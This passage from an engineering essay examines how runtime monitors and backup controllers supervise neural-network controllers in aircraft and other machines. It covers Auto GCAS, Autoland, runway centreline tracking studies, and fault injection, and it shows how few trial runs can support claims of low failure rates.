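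A pilot usually depends less on the aircraft's sensors than a network would. On a clear day, a pilot can see the ground even if the navigation system has failed. A network that takes its position from the same navigation unit as Auto GCAS would have no such check, so it would always be in a similar situation to the Michigan pilot in cloud.

Pilots also contributed to the recoveries. In the 2016 F-22 incident, the cockpit warning was enough for the pilot to recover, and in Arizona the student strengthened the automatic pull-up. A neural network would not benefit from a spoken warning unless its designers had trained it to respond to one.

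Recovery timing is easier to design for a neural network than for a pilot. The designers of Auto GCAS made it wait until a recovery had only 1.5 seconds to spare, because alert pilots would have resented an earlier one. That reason does not apply to a network, which also cannot switch the system off. Auto GCAS could therefore act with 3 seconds to spare, which would leave more room for errors in the navigation data but prevent some low flying.

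### An automatic landing

When an aircraft's crew cannot fly, the backup controller has to keep working until the aircraft has landed and stopped, whereas a pull-up lasts only a few seconds. AIAA's *Autoland System Completes First Emergency Landing of a Civil Aircraft* (2026) reports that a system called Autoland made its first emergency landing in Colorado, in a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air whose pilots had reported losing cabin pressure. The system activated automatically, took control and landed the aircraft.

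This one success is encouraging evidence that a backup can handle a plant that has no safe state in the air. It is almost worthless as a measurement of reliability, because it rules out only a failure probability above 95 per cent. Autoland, like Auto GCAS, is a backup for human pilots.

| Successes with no failures | Failure probability still possible | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Autoland's first emergency landing |
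| 12 | 22% | Auto GCAS on F-16s, if it missed nothing |
| 149 | 2% | Number needed to confirm the 98 per cent figure |
| 300 | 1% | Number needed for one of the tank's safeguards |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | Number needed to test two such safeguards as a pair |

Flying hours support a stronger claim than saves do, though not a very strong one. At the same assumed 200 hours a year each, the 600 F-16s would have flown about 1.4 million hours. If none had flown into the ground in that time, their owners could claim a rate of such crashes below about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour for pilot and system together. The civil aviation target for catastrophic failures is about 2,000 times stricter.

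### Networks on real machines

Neural networks now fly real fighter jets. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the X-62, a modified F-16, used infrared sensor data to guide itself into position to intercept a T-38 jet. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) describes flight tests of other F-16s equipped for AI, in which a "human on the loop" supervises the AI.

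A successful intercept is evidence of the AI's skill, but to judge its safety monitor, an assessor would need to know how often the monitor acted, whether each intervention was necessary and how often a person stepped in first. The last number matters because a careful supervisor takes over early. If the supervisor always acts with five seconds to spare and the monitor would act with two, a hundred flights could pass safely without ever testing the monitor.

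NASA flew a learning network in an F-15 with a floating limiter to stop violent hardovers, but these apparently happened only in simulation. The flight tests therefore mostly checked for unneeded interventions and rough handovers, and the evidence about missed interventions came from simulation.

Smaller machines allow more trials, but there can still be too few to show that a failure is rare. Nesti and colleagues, who ran a network and its monitor on one chip, recorded 3,000 cycles on their rover, none of them late. That result is still consistent with one late cycle in 1,000, which at ten cycles a second would be one every 100 seconds. To show that late cycles occur less than once in about 39 days, they would need about 100 million cycles with none late, or nearly four months of continuous running.

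### Three monitors for a taxiing aircraft

Steering an aircraft along the centreline of a runway has become a common test for monitored networks. The network uses camera images of the runway to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline, and an ordinary controller uses that estimate to steer.

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, presents a version from the aerospace company Collins. Three monitors estimate the distance from the centreline without using the network:

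- The satellite monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time. It is the preferred source.
- The vision monitor finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. The system uses it if satellite data is missing or has the larger error.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, and serves when both of the others are unavailable.

A selector chooses the most trustworthy estimate, and a contingency manager commands the aircraft to continue at normal speed, slow down or stop. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates. It also avoids some needless stops, which matters because a stationary aircraft on a runway is a hazard. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data, and the system uses it only to decide when to resume after slowing or stopping. This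 is a sensible use of such a monitor, since safety does not depend on it alone.

The order of preference follows from how quickly position errors grow. A constant error of 0.05 m/s in the measured sideways velocity puts the estimated position off by 3 m after a minute. An error in measured acceleration grows with the square of the time, so a constant 0.02 m/s² puts the position off by 1 m after 10 seconds and 36 m after a minute. The inertial monitor is therefore useful for little more than bringing the aircraft to a halt.

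To provoke interventions, Cofer used a network that was deliberately trained badly. It had to steer at four in the afternoon after training only on morning images, or at noon after training only on afternoon images. The monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. These demonstrations seem to have taken place in a simulator, and Cofer's slides do not give the number of runs, missed interventions or unneeded stops. Tests of a collision-avoidance network under the same kind of supervision were still being planned at the time.

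The three monitors use different sensors, but they can share an error because the vision monitor resets the satellite monitor's position, and the better of those two gives the inertial monitor its starting point. Suppose a long shadow causes the vision monitor to place the centreline 4 m too far left. If its error estimate is too low, the system may copy the 4 m error into the satellite monitor, and from there into the inertial one. All three would then give the same wrong position. The network also relies on a camera view of the runway, so the same shadow might cause an error there.

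Cofer questions more generally whether engineers can define monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They probably can for the centreline, because a painted line is simple to find and satellite positioning provides a second measurement to check against.

### NASA's runway network

Researchers at NASA and Boeing studied a similar network in a flight simulator. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, first reports how well the network steered without a monitor. Its success rate depended on how far the aircraft could stray before a run counted as a failure. With a limit of 30 ft, almost no runs succeeded. With 40 ft, about half did, and runs that began left of the centreline did better than runs that began right of it. With a very generous limit, all of them succeeded. A success rate for such a network therefore means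 little unless the limit is stated, and the limit should be based on the width of the runway, not on what the network can achieve.

Time of day mattered as much. The developers had trained the network on images taken at 9 a.m. Earlier in the morning the scene was too dark for the network, and in the afternoon the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway that was absent from the training images. At the 40 ft limit, He and colleagues considered the network's performance satisfactory only from about 9 a.m. to 1 p.m.

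*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, turns such findings into 28 rules for a runtime monitor that reads its signals once a second. The rules cover the aircraft (including its speed and starting position), the camera, and the network's output, which must not freeze or jump around. If a rule fails, the monitor can switch to a second network that performs better in those conditions, or to a conventional fallback.

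One rule permits operation only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. It needs only a clock, so it can prevent the afternoon failures even though the network does not detect them. But He and Schumann report that performance falls after 2 p.m., and the earlier analysis put the end of the good period at 1 p.m. The rule leaves at least half an hour in which the monitor would allow the use of a network that its designers knew to be unreliable. Shadows also vary with the season and the runway, so the times would need rechecking when either changes.

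Another rule is meant to catch an aircraft that is already right of the centreline and still heading right. The monitor acts only if this lasts for more than, say, ten seconds, because reacting to every brief lapse would cause too many false alarms. The price of that patience is easy to work out. At 5 m/s, the speed limit in the earlier study, and with the nose pointing 10 degrees off, the aircraft moves sideways by

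5 × sin 10° × 10 ≈ 8.7 m

in ten seconds. That is about 28 ft, or most of the 40 ft allowed.

More seriously, the rule takes the aircraft's position and heading from the network's output. If the network reports that the aircraft is 5 ft left of the centreline when it is 35 ft to the right, the rule does not detect the error. Satellite navigation supplies only the starting position and the speed along the runway, and He and Schumann do not treat its measurements as verified. Collins's arrangement is better protected against this kind of error because it uses separate estimates of position.

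Neither NASA paper reports how many interventions were missed or unneeded. Each simulated run took about three minutes in real time, which limited the number of runs the researchers could do. Three hundred runs would take 15 hours and be enough to support a claimed failure rate of one run in a hundred. The researchers would need 30,000 runs to support a rate of one in 10,000, which would take about two months on one simulator.

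### Dirt on a shared lens

He and Schumann also tested how a speck of dirt on the lens affects steering. They moved a black patch around the image to represent the speck and recorded how well each of the two networks steered. The first network was better overall but failed when the patch was in certain places. He and colleagues had found two such places in their earlier study, one near the horizon and one close to the front wheel, where the network probably detects the painted line. The second network steered less well but was less sensitive to dirt, so the monitor switches to it when a conventional algorithm finds a patch in a place where the first network fails.

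The experiment is close to a direct test of the two networks' independence because it deliberately breaks the camera they share. Overlaying the networks' maps of weak spots would show where a single speck causes both to fail.

Suppose that dirt is equally likely to land anywhere on the lens, and that the first network fails at 10 per cent of positions and the second at 4 per cent. If these failures were independent, both networks would fail at 0.4 per cent of positions. But if both relied on the same stretch of painted line, the first network might fail everywhere the second does. Both would then fail at 4 per cent of positions, and switching to the second network would help in only 60 per cent of the cases where the first fails. The papers include maps that compare the networks, but they do not quantify this overlap or report how often the dirt detector was wrong.

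### Comparing limiters with switches

Researchers have also compared limiters with switches mainly in simulation. The comparisons by Hobbs and colleagues and by Hamilton and colleagues do not show which is safer on a real machine, where delays, worn actuators and sensor errors would affect the two differently. A switch that waits until the last moment to intervene leaves less margin for a slow valve, while a limiter that acts on every command is exposed to sensor bias more of the time.

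A fair comparison on the tank would test the monitor and the limiter with the same network and demand pattern, then repeat every run with the valve slowed from 4 s to 12 s and the gauge reading 5 cm low. It would count overflows and blocked commands separately. If the researchers tuned each mechanism to prevent every overflow on a tank without these faults, and tested it only there, they would learn only which one blocked more commands.

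### Testing independence by injecting faults

Most of these experiments put the fault in the controller. Larson and colleagues injected hardovers into the F-15 network's commands, Cofer trained a network badly, and Nesti and colleagues doubled their network's speed commands. Such tests show that a monitor can catch a bad controller when everything else works, but they do not cover the failure of a sensor, power supply or processor that the controller and monitor share.

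Knight and Leveson, and later Terrosi and colleagues, measured dependence by counting how often two parts failed on the same run, without deliberately breaking anything. Joint failures are rarer than failures of either part, so this method needs a great many runs and suits simulated cars better than real tanks.

Fault injection needs far fewer. The rate of missed interventions caused by shared parts, M1, is a sum with one term for each kind of fault:

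M1 = r₁q₁ + r₂q₂ + …

Here r is how often a fault happens, and q is the probability that it leads to a missed intervention. The owners can estimate r from maintenance records and measure q by causing the fault repeatedly instead of waiting for it to happen.

Suppose the tank's level gauge sticks once in 20 years, the power fails once a year and, in the worst case, each fault happens while the tank is filling. The owners cause each fault 300 times in a tank they have made safe for testing.

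| Fault and design | Faults per hour | Result of 300 trials | Missed interventions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge sticks, monitor reads the same gauge | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ | Monitor fails every time | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Gauge sticks, monitor has its own float switch | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ | Monitor works every time | Below 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Power fails, a spring shuts the valve | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | Valve shuts every time | Below 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

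The separate float switch reduces the contribution from a stuck gauge by a factor of at least about 100. Without fault injection, showing a rate as low as 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ would take about 6,000 years of operation without a missed intervention. Power cuts now contribute the most because they are so much more frequent, although the spring never failed. Showing that their contribution is below 10⁻⁷ would take about 3,400 simulated power cuts, or a spring whose reliability the owners can establish in some other way.

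The trials must resemble the conditions in which real faults will occur. Three hundred tests of a new spring are little evidence of how a rusty one will behave, and a gauge that sticks at 9.0 m may be easier to detect than one whose reading rises too slowly. The owners can inject only the faults they think of. Before the second pump arrived, they could have tested the gauge, power supply and processor thousands of times without discovering that the trip point would be too high when the flow doubled.
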